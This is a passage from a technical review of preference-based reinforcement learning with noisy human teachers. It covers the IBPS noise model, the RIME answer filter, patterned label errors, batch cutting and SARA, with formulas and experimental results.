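| Robot hand with a pen, second dataset (pen-human) | 60% |

The first two figures come from Mu and colleagues, and the third from the drone experiment by Merk and colleagues. Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) obtained the last two in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* by checking two existing sets of human labels for a simulated robot hand that manipulates a pen. All five are above the 10% error rate of B-Pref's Mistake teacher.

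Yang and colleagues describe the labels for the robot hand as exceptionally noisy and say this limited their method's performance. But random answers would contradict the formula only half the time, so noise alone can't explain a rate of 60% unless the sample is small. In a larger sample, that rate means people tended to prefer the clip that the formula scored lower. They may have been judging something else, or the formula may be a poor guide to which of two short clips looks better. A technical fault, such as swapped labels, would have the same effect.

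The scores of controllers trained on these labels don't establish whether the labels for the robot hand contain useful information that the formula misses. The method by Yang and colleagues scored 89 on the first dataset and 70 on the second, and an older method scored 75 and 76. These scores suggest that the labels are informative, because when the same researchers added artificial errors to the labels for a four-legged robot, performance dropped as the error rate approached 50%. But the method by Yang and colleagues also partly imitated the recorded behaviour on the robot-hand tasks, and imitation alone might account for much of its score. A third method scored only 14 and 5 with the same labels. Training the controllers on random labels would show how much the human answers contributed.

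A person's answers can also differ from a formula's because the two use different standards. Most reward models are built on the assumption that a teacher prefers the clip that collects more reward, which *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) calls the partial return model. The paper also considers a regret model, in which the teacher prefers the clip that comes closer to the best possible behaviour. Suppose one robot starts close to its goal and dawdles, while another starts far away and heads straight for it. The first may collect more reward in two seconds, but a teacher who looks at the quality of the decisions will prefer the second. The usual comparison, based on total reward, would count that answer as an error.

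The disagreements in the walking-robot experiment are more likely to be real errors. Mu and colleagues judged the clips by written instructions that closely followed the reward formula: first how stably the robot stood, then how well it moved, then how upright it was. They also agreed with the formula more often as the difference in reward grew, as expected if small differences are hard to see. People applying a different standard might keep disagreeing with the formula however large the difference became.

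A learner that took the 60% figure at face value would treat each answer as evidence for the opposite preference and train the robot hand to do what people had rejected.

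## A learner that models its teacher's mistakes

To weight an answer correctly, a learner has to judge how likely the teacher was to get it wrong. APRIL, which learned the mountain-car task from about 15 comparisons, had no model of the teacher's mistakes. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag report in *On-board Robot Interactive Training* that they could not ignore those mistakes once they tried the method on a physical robot.

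They therefore extended APRIL with a formula for the chance of a wrong answer. In 2013, Akrour and colleagues tested the new algorithm, Interactive Bayesian Policy Search (IBPS), on a small wheeled robot and in a simulated grid. *Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014) applied the same formula to several more tasks.

### Errors below a threshold

As in APRIL, the reward of a trajectory is a weighted sum, w · u. In the robot and grid tasks, the vector u records how much time the robot spent in each state, with earlier steps counting for more. The weights, w, form a vector of length 1. If the teacher's true weights are w*, the margin between two trajectories u and u′ is

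z = w* · (u − u′)

and the teacher should prefer u when z is positive.

The formula gives the teacher a threshold, δ. If the margin is at least δ in either direction, the teacher always answers correctly. Below δ, the answer becomes more random as the margin shrinks:

P(teacher prefers u) = 1/2 + z / (2δ)

With δ = 0.4, the teacher is right 75% of the time at a margin of 0.2, 62.5% at 0.1, and 50% at zero, which is no better than guessing.

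The learner doesn't know δ. Akrour and colleagues assume that it is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and M, where M is the largest margin at which the designer thinks the teacher could still err. The learner then averages over every possible δ. For a margin z between 0 and M, the answer is certain to be right if δ is below z, and the formula above applies if δ is between z and M. The average is therefore

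P(right answer) = (1/M) · [ ∫₀ᶻ 1 dδ + ∫_z^M (1/2 + z/(2δ)) dδ ]

= (1/M) · [ z + (M − z)/2 + (z/2) · ln(M/z) ]

= 1/2 + (z/(2M)) · (1 + ln(M/z))

The logarithm comes from integrating 1/δ. Under this formula, the teacher errs 33% of the time at a margin of M/10, 20% at M/4, 8% at M/2 and never at M or above.

The learner uses the same expression to judge candidate weights. If all weights were equally likely at the start, then after a series of answers

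probability of w ∝ product over answers i of [ 1/2 + (zᵢ/(2M)) · (1 + ln(M/|zᵢ|)) ]

Here zᵢ is how much higher the candidate w scores the trajectory the teacher preferred than the other trajectory. It is negative if the candidate disagrees with the teacher, and the software limits it to between −M and M. Suppose one candidate scores the preferred trajectory M/2 higher than the other, and a second candidate scores it M/4 lower. The teacher's answer multiplies the first candidate's probability by 0.92 and the second's by 0.20, so the ratio of the first to the second grows by a factor of 4.6.

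The curve looks much like the one Gaussian noise would produce. Its advantages are that δ can be eliminated exactly, without numerical integration, and that M has the same units as the reward. For example, if the entries of u add up to 1, the rewards of two trajectories can differ by at most √2. Setting M to √2/2 then means the teacher never misorders two trajectories whose rewards differ by more than half that limit.

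### One threshold or many

Akrour and colleagues gave each of the teacher's answers its own δ instead of using one δ for all of them, because a single abnormally large mistake could otherwise stop the learner from finding weights that fit the other answers. They also wanted to allow for teachers who change their minds and for several people taking turns as the teacher.

Suppose the teacher has answered ten queries. Under the true weights, nine of them have a margin of 0.3M, and the teacher got all nine right. The tenth has a margin of 0.8M, and the teacher got it wrong. A false set of weights agrees with all ten answers, each by a margin of 0.3M. The false weights end up 77 times as probable as the true ones if each answer has its own δ, and nearly 1,500 times as probable if all ten share one δ. When δ is shared, the true weights can account for the mistake only if δ is above 0.8M, and a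 teacher with a threshold that high would have been unlikely to get all nine closer comparisons right.

Using separate values of δ slows learning from a reliable teacher. Suppose the teacher gets all ten answers right, at margins of 0.3M, and the false weights contradict one of them by the same margin. With a single δ, the true weights end up about 30 times as probable as the false ones, because the other nine answers are evidence that the teacher is reliable. With separate values, they end up only 5 times as probable.

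The formula in IBPS doesn't really model the teacher's competence, although Akrour and colleagues say the robot gradually models it along with the teacher's preferences. The formula gives every new answer a fresh δ from the same range, so after fifty correct answers in a row the learner allows for mistakes exactly as much as it did at the start. Its estimate of the teacher's competence is in effect M, which the designer sets in advance.

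The formula also covers only some kinds of mistake. It allows for errors on near-ties and on pairs of equally bad behaviours, because the margin is small in both cases. But it rules out slips on obvious comparisons, such as those made by the scripted "mistaken" teacher in *Residual Reward Models*, which gets 10% or 15% of all answers wrong. Li and colleagues use a more general formula, in which the chance of a flipped answer can depend on anything about the two trajectories, including whether the football is visible. The threshold model is the special case where only the margin matters.

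If the teacher errs on a pair whose margin is M or more, the learner multiplies the probability of the true weights by zero, and no later answer can restore it. Separate thresholds therefore protect the true weights only from mistakes on pairs with margins below M.

### Choosing queries as if every answer were right

Ideally, the learner would ask the query whose answer will most improve the controller it recommends afterwards. But scoring a single pair this way means solving two reinforcement learning problems, one for each possible answer. Expected utility of selection (EUS), which counts only the value of the behaviour the teacher picks, avoids solving either. It leads to the same query if the teacher never errs.

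Akrour and colleagues worked out how much this shortcut can cost when the teacher does err. A teacher who gets a pair with margin z wrong picks a trajectory that is worth z less than the other. The expected loss is therefore z times the chance of an error:

loss(z) = z · [ 1/2 − (z/(2M)) · (1 + ln(M/z)) ]

| Margin | Chance of a wrong answer | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05M | 40% | 0.020M |
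| 0.1M | 33% | 0.033M |
| 0.285M | 18% | 0.051M |
| 0.5M | 8% | 0.038M |
| 0.75M | 2% | 0.013M |
| M | 0% | 0 |

The loss is greatest at a margin of about 0.285M, where it is M/19.6. On a near-tie the teacher is often wrong but the loss from a mistake is small, while near M the loss from a mistake is large but mistakes hardly ever happen. A pair would reach the maximum loss only if every set of weights still plausible to the learner gave it that margin.

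A learner can therefore choose its query as if the teacher never erred and lose at most M/19.6 in expected reward compared with the ideal query. In the robot experiment, M is 1/2, so the loss is at most about 0.025. The learner ignores mistakes only when choosing the query, and still uses the noise formula to interpret the answer.

The guarantee covers only the next query and assumes that the software finds the best pair. IBPS takes some shortcuts in finding that pair. Like APRIL, it always compares a new trajectory with the current best, although Akrour and colleagues acknowledge that the best pair may not include the current best. The software finds the new trajectory in the following steps.

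1. Draw one set of weights from the current distribution.
2. Use reinforcement learning to find the best controller for those weights, and compute the average trajectory it produces.
3. Collect all the weights that rate this trajectory above the best one so far, and average them in proportion to their probability.
4. Find the best controller for the averaged weights, and repeat from step 3 until the score stops rising.

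Akrour and colleagues prove that the score never falls from one round to the next. The search can still stop at a result that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall, so the software restarts it from different weights (50 times on the robot) and keeps the best result. Standard algorithms can't directly maximise the score that allows for the teacher's mistakes, because it isn't a weighted sum. Ignoring those mistakes makes each round an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a fixed reward, which these algorithms can handle.

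### One wrong answer on a real robot

Akrour and colleagues tested IBPS on an e-puck, a small wheeled robot with a low-resolution camera. It had to drive up to a stationary robot whose lights were on, a simplified version of docking in a robot swarm. The software reduced each camera image to one of 16 states: five distances combined with three directions, plus "nothing in sight". In each state the robot could stay put, move forwards or backwards, or turn left or right. A controller assigns one of these five actions to each state, so there are about 150 billion possible controllers.

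After each demonstration of 80 time steps, the teacher triggered the robot's front sensors for "better than the best so far" or its back sensors for "worse". According to Akrour and colleagues, whose workshop paper seems to describe the same runs, the side sensors meant "neither". The software recorded that answer as two contradictory preferences, one in each direction. Under the noise formula, this favours weights that score the two trajectories equally. Such weights gain a factor of 3.5 over weights that score the trajectories M/2 apart.

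After five answers, all five runs had produced a controller that reached the goal. Five binary answers can distinguish at most 32 possibilities, so the robot must have had other information. The researchers had designed the states by hand and given the robot a table of how its actions lead from one state to another, so the teacher only had to convey which states were good. The task was also fairly easy, as the workshop paper acknowledges, because the robot could reach its target without ever losing sight of it.

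In one run, the teacher's third answer was wrong. The weight on "nothing in sight" then rose above all the others, so the learner's best controller aimed to lose sight of the target. The learner recovered one round later.

The mistake did not permanently remove good weights, as a hard cut could have. But this was a single recovery in an easy task. Akrour and colleagues did not run the same learner without its noise model, so the next answer might have corrected a simpler learner just as quickly. The workshop paper also reports a drop in average performance at the sixth step and attributes it to a teacher's mistake in one run. That is hard to reconcile with a mistake at the third answer and a recovery one round later, so there may have been a second mistake or another cause.

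The teachers were the researchers themselves. They knew the algorithm and the task and still made mistakes, so an ordinary user would probably make at least as many.

### Distrusting a competent teacher

The designer has to guess M. To test the effect of a wrong guess, Akrour and colleagues used a simulated grid of 25 squares with a scripted teacher. The agent starts in the centre and has to reach a corner. It can stay where it is or try to move in one of four directions, and half of its attempted moves fail. The hidden reward is highest in the goal corner and falls with distance from it.

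In the experiment, M_E set how error-prone the scripted teacher was, and M_A was the value of M that the learner assumed. Each could be 1/4, 1/2 or 1. At a margin of 0.2, a teacher with these values errs 1%, 12% or 24% of the time, respectively. The researchers ran each of the six combinations in which M_A was at least as large as M_E 21 times, so the learner either assumed the correct value or overestimated how error-prone the teacher was.

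The teacher's real reliability mattered most. A learner that had a good teacher (M_E = 1/4) but badly underrated it (M_A = 1) still learned faster than one that correctly judged a mediocre teacher (M_E = 1/2).

Underrating the good teacher had an unexpected effect, though. The teacher followed the same rule in both cases but made more mistakes when the learner assumed M_A = 1 than when it assumed 1/4.

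This happens because the learner's assumption about M_A affects which trajectories it shows the teacher. Suppose one set of weights scores the first trajectory in a pair 0.2 higher than the second, and another set scores it 0.2 lower. One answer shifts the odds between the two sets by a factor of 92 if the learner assumes M_A = 1/4, but only 3.2 if it assumes M_A = 1. The second learner needs about four such answers to catch up, and meanwhile it keeps showing poor trajectories. These tend to be about equally bad, so the margins are small and the teacher errs more often, which slows the learner further. With a competent teacher whom the learner trusted, Akrour and colleagues saw the opposite cycle, and the error rate fell faster than linearly.

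This reverses the pattern of the bisecting learner, whose questions became harder as it approached a tie. IBPS looks for a behaviour that could be much better than the best so far, so the teacher probably sees larger differences once the learner has found a good behaviour to compare against.

In *Programming by Feedback*, which repeats this experiment, Akrour and colleagues write that distrust increased mistakes whatever the teacher's true competence. Their plot of error rates doesn't establish this for every teacher, because it includes only four of the six combinations and shows more than one value of M_A only for the most competent teacher.

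### Trusting too much

Neither study tested a learner that overestimated its teacher's accuracy, but the formula suggests that this could be much worse. Suppose the teacher's real M is 1 and the learner assumes 1/4. At a margin of 0.3, the teacher errs 17% of the time, but the learner assigns zero probability to an error. A single wrong answer therefore permanently eliminates the true weights, and the chance of at least one in ten such queries is 84%.

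Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested what happens when a learner overestimates or underestimates its teacher's reliability. They used the Bradley-Terry formula, in which a larger rationality constant, β, means a more reliable teacher. In simulated grids, a learner received five answers and had to choose among 1,000 possible reward functions. It assumed β = 1, used the true β, or estimated β beforehand. Assuming β = 1 seriously harmed learning when the teacher's true β was much lower, but did little harm when it was higher.

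Ghosal and colleagues also explain the asymmetry mathematically. If the teacher never errs, the true reward fits the answers as well as any other reward does, whatever β the learner assumes. If the teacher errs on a pair with margin z, the likelihood of the true reward is at most exp(−βz). For a margin of 2, this limit is 0.14 when β = 1 and 0.00005 when β = 5. They therefore advise designers who can't estimate a teacher's reliability to guess low.

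This advice seems to conflict with the grid experiment by Akrour and colleagues, but that experiment used random queries, so distrusting the teacher couldn't lead the learner to choose worse questions.

In another simulation, Ghosal and colleagues let the learner decide whether to ask for a comparison, a demonstration or a signal to stop the robot. The teacher was very reliable at comparisons (β = 10) and very unreliable at demonstrations (β = 0.1). A learner that assumed β = 1 for all three kinds of feedback when choosing its queries learned much less well than one that used the correct values, partly because it underrated the comparisons. Underestimating a teacher's reliability can therefore impair learning when it affects what the learner asks, though the learner here was choosing between kinds of feedback rather than between pairs of behaviours.

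A designer could measure the teacher's reliability instead of guessing it. Ghosal and colleagues did so by telling people which reward to aim for and checking their answers against it. They used 20 calibration queries in the simulations, which is more than the whole query budget in some of Akrour and colleagues' tasks. In a study with seven people, calibration made little difference when the learner used only comparisons, because people answered them almost perfectly. It helped considerably when the learner could choose between comparisons and demonstrations, which the researchers had deliberately made difficult.

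In a talk about IBPS, *Robotic modelling of the teacher's values and mistakes*, Sebag (2013) summarized the practical lesson as "a bit of care is helpful; not too much". The two sets of experiments together support this. But as with probabilistic bisection, too much care is safer than too little, because later answers can still correct a learner that underestimates its teacher's reliability.

### How many answers the tasks took

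| Task | Size of the problem | Runs | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-puck robot | 16 states | 5 | 5 |
| Grid world | 25 states | 21 per setting | About 30 |
| Nao robot, shorter task | 13 states | 5 | 10 |
| Nao robot, longer task | 20 states | 5 | 24 |
| Cart-pole | 9 features | 48 | 2 |
| Bicycle | 210 controller parameters | 21 | 15 |

The e-puck result comes from the 2013 study, and the other counts come from *Programming by Feedback*. Scripted teachers answered the queries in the grid world, cart-pole and bicycle tasks.

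The number of answers the learner needed depended heavily on how it described behaviour. It needed about 30 in the grid world, which has only 25 squares, and Akrour and colleagues attribute this to their description of trajectories. The description lists the time spent in each square but not which squares are next to each other, so when the learner finds out that one square is good, it learns nothing about the neighbouring squares.

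The Nao, a humanoid robot, had to reach a target posture such as a raised hand. Each demonstration lasted ten actions. In the 13-state version, the robot could reach the target in five actions. In the 20-state version it needed all ten, so after a single wrong action the teacher would not see it reach the target in that demonstration. That may be why the 20-state version took more than twice as many answers. Akrour and colleagues don't say who judged the Nao, but they write on their conference poster that all the experts made mistakes, themselves included.

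In the cart-pole task, the controller moves a cart to keep a pole upright. Two answers were enough at every noise setting, compared with about 15 for an earlier method by Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli. But the plotted averages never fall below 0.65, so after one answer the pole was already balanced for about two thirds of the demonstration or more. The learner also had a model of the physics fitted to 33,000 recorded transitions, and one of its nine features was centred close to the balanced position. The task was therefore too easy to show much about how well the learner copes with mistakes.

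The bicycle task is a stronger test because the controller is a neural network with 210 parameters. With most controllers, the bicycle either falls over within 300 time steps or stays up for all 30,000. IBPS's successor needed 15 answers on average, compared with about 20 for the method by Wilson and colleagues, which chose from only five discrete actions. Akrour and colleagues attribute the improvement to learning preferences over trajectories, which take far fewer numbers to describe than controllers do.

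They call this the result for a "low noise setting", but they give its parameters as M_E = M_A = 1. Those are the highest values they used anywhere, and they represent the noisiest teacher in the grid world and the cart-pole. The label could still be right, because M has the same units as the reward, and a value of 1 would mean little noise if bicycle rides differed in reward by much more than 1. The researchers don't make this argument, and the label may be a mistake. They also write that the results "gracefully degrade" as noise increases, but they plot only this one setting. The 15 answers are therefore poor evidence about either reliable or unreliable teachers.

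Even with a perfect teacher, a small number of answers doesn't guarantee success. In an earlier grid-world experiment in the workshop paper, the scripted teacher never erred, yet only 75% of 41 runs had reached the target after 60 answers. Akrour and colleagues blame the limited sample of weights that the software used to represent its beliefs, and a teacher who gave no credit for staying at the goal. The later version of IBPS refreshed the sample as it ran, and its scripted teacher rewarded time spent at the goal.

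All these tasks have small state spaces or short lists of features, and in most of them a script gave the answers. Akrour (2024) says in a later talk, *Programming Markovian Policies by Human Feedback*, that methods based on deep neural networks need 500 answers or more. He adds that researchers still test most preference-learning methods on simulated users, and that little is known about how well these match real users.

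## Detecting and correcting suspect answers in deep reinforcement learning

In deep reinforcement learning, the controller and the reward model are neural networks, and a learner usually needs hundreds or thousands of answers. Giving that many answers is a lot of work for the teacher, but the learner can then check each one against the others, which it can hardly do with a dozen. An answer is suspect if a model fitted to the rest gives it a very low probability. This may be because the teacher made a mistake or because the model is wrong.

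Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, added a filter for suspect answers to PEBBLE, the algorithm that lets the robot explore before it asks the teacher questions. They measured how well the filter worked at different error rates and query budgets.

### Dropping and flipping answers

RIME scores each answer by its surprise, which depends on the probability p that the reward model gave to that answer:

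surprise = −ln p

The surprise is 0.69 if p was 50%, 2.3 if p was 10% and 6.9 if p was 0.1%. Before each round of training, the software scores all the answers collected so far.

- If the surprise is below a lower threshold, the software uses the answer as it stands.
- If the surprise is above 6.9, the software flips the answer and trains on the opposite preference.
- If the surprise is in between, the software leaves the answer out of this round but may use it in a later one.

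The filter relies on the finding that neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise individual mistakes. Wrong answers should therefore stand out until the network memorises them.

The lower threshold comes from a short argument. Suppose no correct answer has a surprise above ρ. The model then gives every correct answer a probability of at least exp(−ρ), which leaves at most 1 − exp(−ρ) for a wrong one. The surprise of a wrong answer is therefore at least

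−ln(1 − exp(−ρ)) ≈ −ln ρ + ρ/2

If ρ is 0.1, every correct answer scores at most 0.1 and every wrong one at least 2.35, so the two are easy to separate. The software takes ρ to be the largest loss among the answers it used in the previous round. It then raises the threshold by one to three standard deviations of the surprise, because a correct answer about an unfamiliar behaviour can also score high. This increase shrinks during training.

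The argument doesn't help with near-ties, where the model gives each answer a probability of about 50%. Right and wrong answers then both have a surprise of about 0.69, so no threshold can separate them.

On clearer pairs, a surprising answer may still be right. If the teacher errs with probability ε and the model's probabilities are accurate, the chance that an answer is wrong is

(1 − p)ε / [(1 − p)ε + p(1 − ε)]

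An answer is more likely to be wrong than right only when p, the probability the model assigned to it, is below the error rate ε. At an error rate of 10%, an answer assigned a probability of 5% has a 68% chance of being wrong, so dropping such answers discards about one correct answer for every two mistakes. Flipping an answer assigned a probability of 0.1% is much safer, because 99% of such answers are wrong.

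With few answers, the model's probabilities won't be accurate, and it may fit a mistake so closely that the mistake has almost no surprise.

The filter therefore needs a reasonable reward model early on. PEBBLE's reward model is still untrained when the exploration phase ends. RIME uses that phase to train the reward model to predict the exploration bonus, which the robot earns by reaching unfamiliar states. Cheng and colleagues call this a warm start. The warm start also reduces a drop in performance they saw when PEBBLE switched from the exploration bonus to the learned reward.

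### Paying for errors with answers

Cheng and colleagues used three walking or running tasks and three robot-arm tasks, with a scripted teacher that flipped answers at random. To measure the trade-off between the teacher's error rate and the number of answers, they first raised the error rate with the budget fixed and then doubled the budget. The table gives RIME's results, averaged over five runs. Walker and Quadruped scores are returns out of 1,000, and button-press scores are success rates.

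| Task and base budget | 10% errors | 20% errors | 20%, budget doubled | 30% errors | 30%, budget doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, 500 answers | 909 | 806 | 894 | 493 | 741 |
| Quadruped, 2,000 answers | 484 | 400 | 477 | 117 | 301 |
| Button press, 10,000 answers | 99.9% | 92.2% | 93.4% | 38.8% | 80.0% |

With 500 answers, Walker's return falls by almost half as the error rate rises from 10% to 30%. Adding another 500 answers recovers about 60% of that loss.

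Information theory similarly predicts, from the channel limit, that a learner needs about 1.9 times as many answers at a 20% error rate as at 10%, and 4.5 times as many at 30%. Doubling the budget nearly restored the walking scores at 20% but fell well short at 30%. On a fourth task, hammering a screw into a wall, RIME's success rate with 20,000 answers fell from 46.5% to 1.8% as the error rate rose from 10% to 30%. With 80,000 answers it reached 58.5%. The results varied so much between runs that they agree only roughly with the prediction.

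At higher error rates, RIME fell short of what information theory allows. By that standard, a 40% error rate requires about 18 times as many answers as a 10% rate. Cheng and colleagues gave RIME 10,000 answers on Walker, 20 times the base budget, but at a 40% error rate its return was only 555. With the same budget at 45%, its return was 313, not much better than the 217 it scored when half the answers were wrong and so carried no information.

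At moderate error rates, RIME's filter helped more than doubling the query budget. With 20% errors on Walker, RIME scored 806 with 500 answers, while PEBBLE scored 656 with 1,000. But with 30% errors and the base budget, RIME did no better than PEBBLE on Quadruped (117 against 125) and did worse on the hammer task (1.8% against 15.7%).

Cheng and colleagues also tested the filter and the warm start separately, at a 30% error rate with the doubled budgets.

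| | Walker, 1,000 answers | Button press, 20,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Neither (PEBBLE) | 431 | 22.0% |
| Warm start only | 483 | 25.8% |
| Filter only | 457 | 64.7% |
| Both | 741 | 80.0% |

The filter worked fairly well on its own with 20,000 answers, but with 1,000 it achieved almost nothing until the warm start gave it a better initial reward model.

The lower threshold settled at 0.97 on Walker and 0.71 on button press. At those values, the filter dropped answers that the reward model gave a probability below 38% and 49%, respectively. On button press, RIME was therefore learning almost entirely from answers that already agreed with its reward model. This works if the model is mostly right by then, but where the model is wrong, the filter will discard the answers that could correct it.

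Setting the threshold too low from the start severely hurt performance. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, the return on Walker was 98, far below PEBBLE's 431. A new reward model's predictions are uncertain for most pairs, so this threshold probably led to most of the early answers being rejected.

A simpler filter drops a growing share of the answers with the highest losses, up to a limit that Cheng and colleagues set at 30%. When 30% of the answers were wrong, it nearly matched RIME on Quadruped and button press but did worse on Walker and the hammer task. In that test the limit equaled the true error rate, which a designer wouldn't normally know. Softening the labels hardly helped, as Lee and colleagues had found earlier.

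### Methods built to need fewer answers

Cheng and colleagues also tested three methods designed to learn more from each answer than PEBBLE does. SURF uses its own reward model to label extra pairs. RUNE steers the robot towards behaviours that its reward models score differently. MRN adjusts the reward model according to how well the resulting controller performs. The table gives averages over five error rates from 10% to 30%.

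| | Walker | Cheetah | Quadruped | Button press | Sweep | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 692 | 605 | 209 | 50% | 19% | 26% |
| SURF | 211 | 341 | 126 | 43% | 16% | 11% |
| RUNE | 584 | 424 | 153 | 27% | 15% | 12% |
| MRN | 537 | 539 | 140 | 43% | 15% | 6% |
| RIME | 838 | 602 | 416 | 86% | 52% | 42% |

These averages understate the harm from errors because Cheng and colleagues at least doubled the query budgets at error rates of 20% and above. Every method got the same extra answers, so the comparison between methods is still fair.

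All three efficient methods averaged below PEBBLE on all six tasks. Cheng and colleagues conclude that pursuing feedback efficiency makes a learner rely too much on the quality of the feedback. MRN's results fit this conclusion best, because it beat PEBBLE on Walker, Quadruped and the hammer task when the teacher never erred but lost on all three when the teacher made mistakes.

A later study supports the conclusion less well. Li and colleagues ran PEBBLE, SURF and RUNE on the same six tasks with random error rates of 10% to 40%. SURF again did much worse than PEBBLE on Walker and Cheetah. They think this is because SURF trains on labels from a reward model that has already learned the mistakes. But RUNE did about as well as PEBBLE on all three walking tasks, and SURF beat PEBBLE on button press at every error rate except 40%. A method that needs fewer answers can be more sensitive to errors,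 but this seems to depend on how it reduces the number it needs.

Neither study shows whether choosing the queries made errors more harmful. Cheng and colleagues selected queries by ensemble disagreement for every method and never tested random selection.

### Five students and a backflip

Cheng and colleagues also tested RIME with five students who knew nothing about robotics. The students had to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips and received no instruction beyond that goal. Each student gave 100 answers to RIME and 100 to PEBBLE. The software shuffled the two sets of clips together, so the students didn't know which algorithm they were teaching. Labelling took about five minutes, or 20 including waiting time.

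Nearly 40% of the answers contradicted a reward formula experts had written for the task, but RIME still learned to do consecutive backflips and clearly outperformed PEBBLE.

This is hard to reconcile with the simulations, where RIME failed at a 40% error rate on Cheetah even with 10,000 answers. If 40% of the students' answers had been random errors, 100 answers would have carried at most three bits of information. The students' mistakes were probably not random. Many may have been on near-ties, where a wrong answer does little harm, and others may reflect a difference between what the students wanted and what the formula measures. A teacher who makes such mistakes can be much more useful than one would expect from the error rate.

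### Errors that follow a pattern

The filter flags answers that don't fit the rest, so it should work best when errors are scattered at random. Li and colleagues tested what happens when the chance of an error depends on what the clips show. They used the same six tasks as Cheng and colleagues, with error rates from 10% to 40% and five runs per setting.

They flipped answers according to several patterns. Some errors fell on pairs of similar clips, with similarity measured either directly or after a neural network had compressed each clip into a short list of numbers. Others fell on pairs that differed greatly in one feature, such as the torque at the robot's joints. "Margin" errors fell on the pairs where the current reward model predicted the smallest difference in reward. Hybrid patterns combined margin errors with one of the other types.

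The filter did worst on Cheetah. The table compares RIME with PEBBLE on that task at a 30% error rate.

| Where the errors fell | RIME, with filter | PEBBLE, no filter |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 473 | 466 |
| Similar clips | 381 | 399 |
| Similar clips, after compression | 369 | 490 |
| Large difference in torque | 440 | 307 |
| Smallest predicted margin | 182 | 322 |
| Similar clips and small margin | 295 | 514 |
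| Similar after compression and small margin | 433 | 440 |
| Large torque difference and small margin | 403 | 356 |

Margin errors are hard to detect because the reward model gives the right and wrong answers about even odds. The filter therefore keeps these errors and can discard correct answers to clearer pairs instead. At a 40% error rate, RIME's return on Cheetah was 2 with margin errors and 309 with random ones.

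Real teachers don't know which pairs the reward model predicts with low confidence, so they wouldn't make margin errors in exactly this form. But active selection shows them many of these pairs, and some are hard for people too.

Patterned errors were sometimes less harmful than random ones. In several tasks, RIME performed better with torque errors, perhaps because mistakes about one kind of behaviour are easier to recognise. Errors on similar clips can also do less harm, because such clips usually have similar rewards. But across all the patterns, including one designed to evade the filter, RIME did worse than with random errors in 65 of 96 settings on the walking tasks and 49 of 60 on the arm tasks.

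Li and colleagues write that methods without a filter can outperform RIME in the majority of settings, but their counts don't show that a learner is usually better off without the filter. They counted how often RIME failed to come first among four methods, which was 94% of settings on Cheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. Four equally good methods would each miss first place 75% of the time, and RIME missed it less often than that on Walker and Quadruped.

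PEBBLE is the fairer comparison, since RIME is PEBBLE with a filter and a warm start. With patterned errors, their published averages put PEBBLE ahead in these settings:

| Task | Settings in which PEBBLE beat RIME |
|---|---|
| Cheetah | 18 of 28 |
| Walker | 8 of 28 |
| Quadruped | 4 of 28 |
| Hammer | 7 of 16 |
| Button press | 1 of 16 |
| Sweep | 1 of 16 |

The filter therefore helped more often than it hurt, but a designer couldn't have predicted that Cheetah would be the exception. Many of the differences are also small compared with the variation between runs.

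Li and colleagues used vision-language models, which interpret images and text, to test whether an automated teacher's errors follow a pattern. The smallest model was wrong on 46% of pairs when judging how upright a pole was. The learner still did far better than with random errors at the same rate, scoring −201 rather than −2,237. The model's mistakes were mostly on images that looked alike. Learners taught by the two larger models did worse than with random errors, but each model had only one run. In a football task, the robot did not learn to score with any of the models, and one wrong answer came from a model that had not detected the ball in the goal.

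A designer who knows which pairs a teacher tends to get wrong can simply leave them out. Li and colleagues did this for a teacher who errs on similar clips by dropping the most similar pairs. On Walker, this consistently beat RIME alone when they also knew how many answers were wrong. Without that number, they trained on the half of the pairs least likely to contain errors, which helped at error rates of 30% and 40%. In practice, a designer would also need answers to find out how the teacher errs.

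### Counting votes

The batch-cutting method by Xie and colleagues keeps every reward model that agrees with enough of the answers in a batch, without trying to identify which answers are wrong. They compared it with PEBBLE-style reward learning on three simulated tasks, using batches of ten.

| Task | Method | No errors | 10% errors | 20% errors | 30% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole | PEBBLE-style | 143 | 101 | 52 | 43 |
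| | Batch cutting | 138 | 137 | 131 | 111 |
| Walking | PEBBLE-style | 444 | 421 | 402 | 277 |
| | Batch cutting | 459 | 441 | 447 | 417 |
| Humanoid standing up | PEBBLE-style | 107 | 86 | 84 | 69 |
| | Batch cutting | 135 | 148 | 118 | 107 |

When the teacher made no errors, the two methods did about equally well on the first two tasks. As errors increased, the performance of batch cutting fell much less, though it still needed more answers from a less reliable teacher. For the walking task, Xie and colleagues used 80 batches with no errors and 120 at a 20% error rate. On the other tasks, they increased the number of batches by between a third and 60%.

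The method requires every batch to stay within the error limit. The experiments made this easy because the learner's limit matched the true error rate and the software flipped answers within each batch. A real teacher's mistakes would be less evenly spread.

The limit also retains reward models that miss a real preference. If the limit is two and the preference affects only two answers in a batch, a reward model that lacks it is not eliminated. Active selection can expose the error later by asking more questions on which the remaining models disagree. But 50 answers make only five batches, which may be too few to expose the error.

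### Rewarding similarity

*Similarity as Reward Alignment* (Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025) introduces SARA, a method that puts all the preferred clips in one group and all the rejected clips in another, instead of comparing the two clips in each pair. It trains a neural network to represent each group as a list of numbers, so that random subsets of the same group get similar lists and the two groups get different ones. The reward for a new behaviour is its similarity to the preferred group. One mislabelled clip has little effect on this reward if most of the other preferred clips have something in common.

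Rajaram and colleagues used existing sets of 100 to 500 labelled pairs and flipped up to 40% of the clear preferences. Controllers learned only from recorded behaviour. On recordings of a simulated hopping robot, SARA's score fell only from 84.7 with no added errors to 82.9 with 20% of the clear preferences flipped. The score of Preference Transformer, a method based on the Bradley-Terry formula, fell from 74.5 to 49.8. At 40%, SARA scored 65.8 and Preference Transformer scored 58.7.

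Across six tasks and four error rates, SARA beat Preference Transformer in 16 of 24 settings. Its advantage was more in consistency than in peak performance. On another set of hopping data with no added errors, it scored 80, while the best method scored 108. Rajaram and colleagues don't recommend it as a replacement for Bradley-Terry models when the answers are good.

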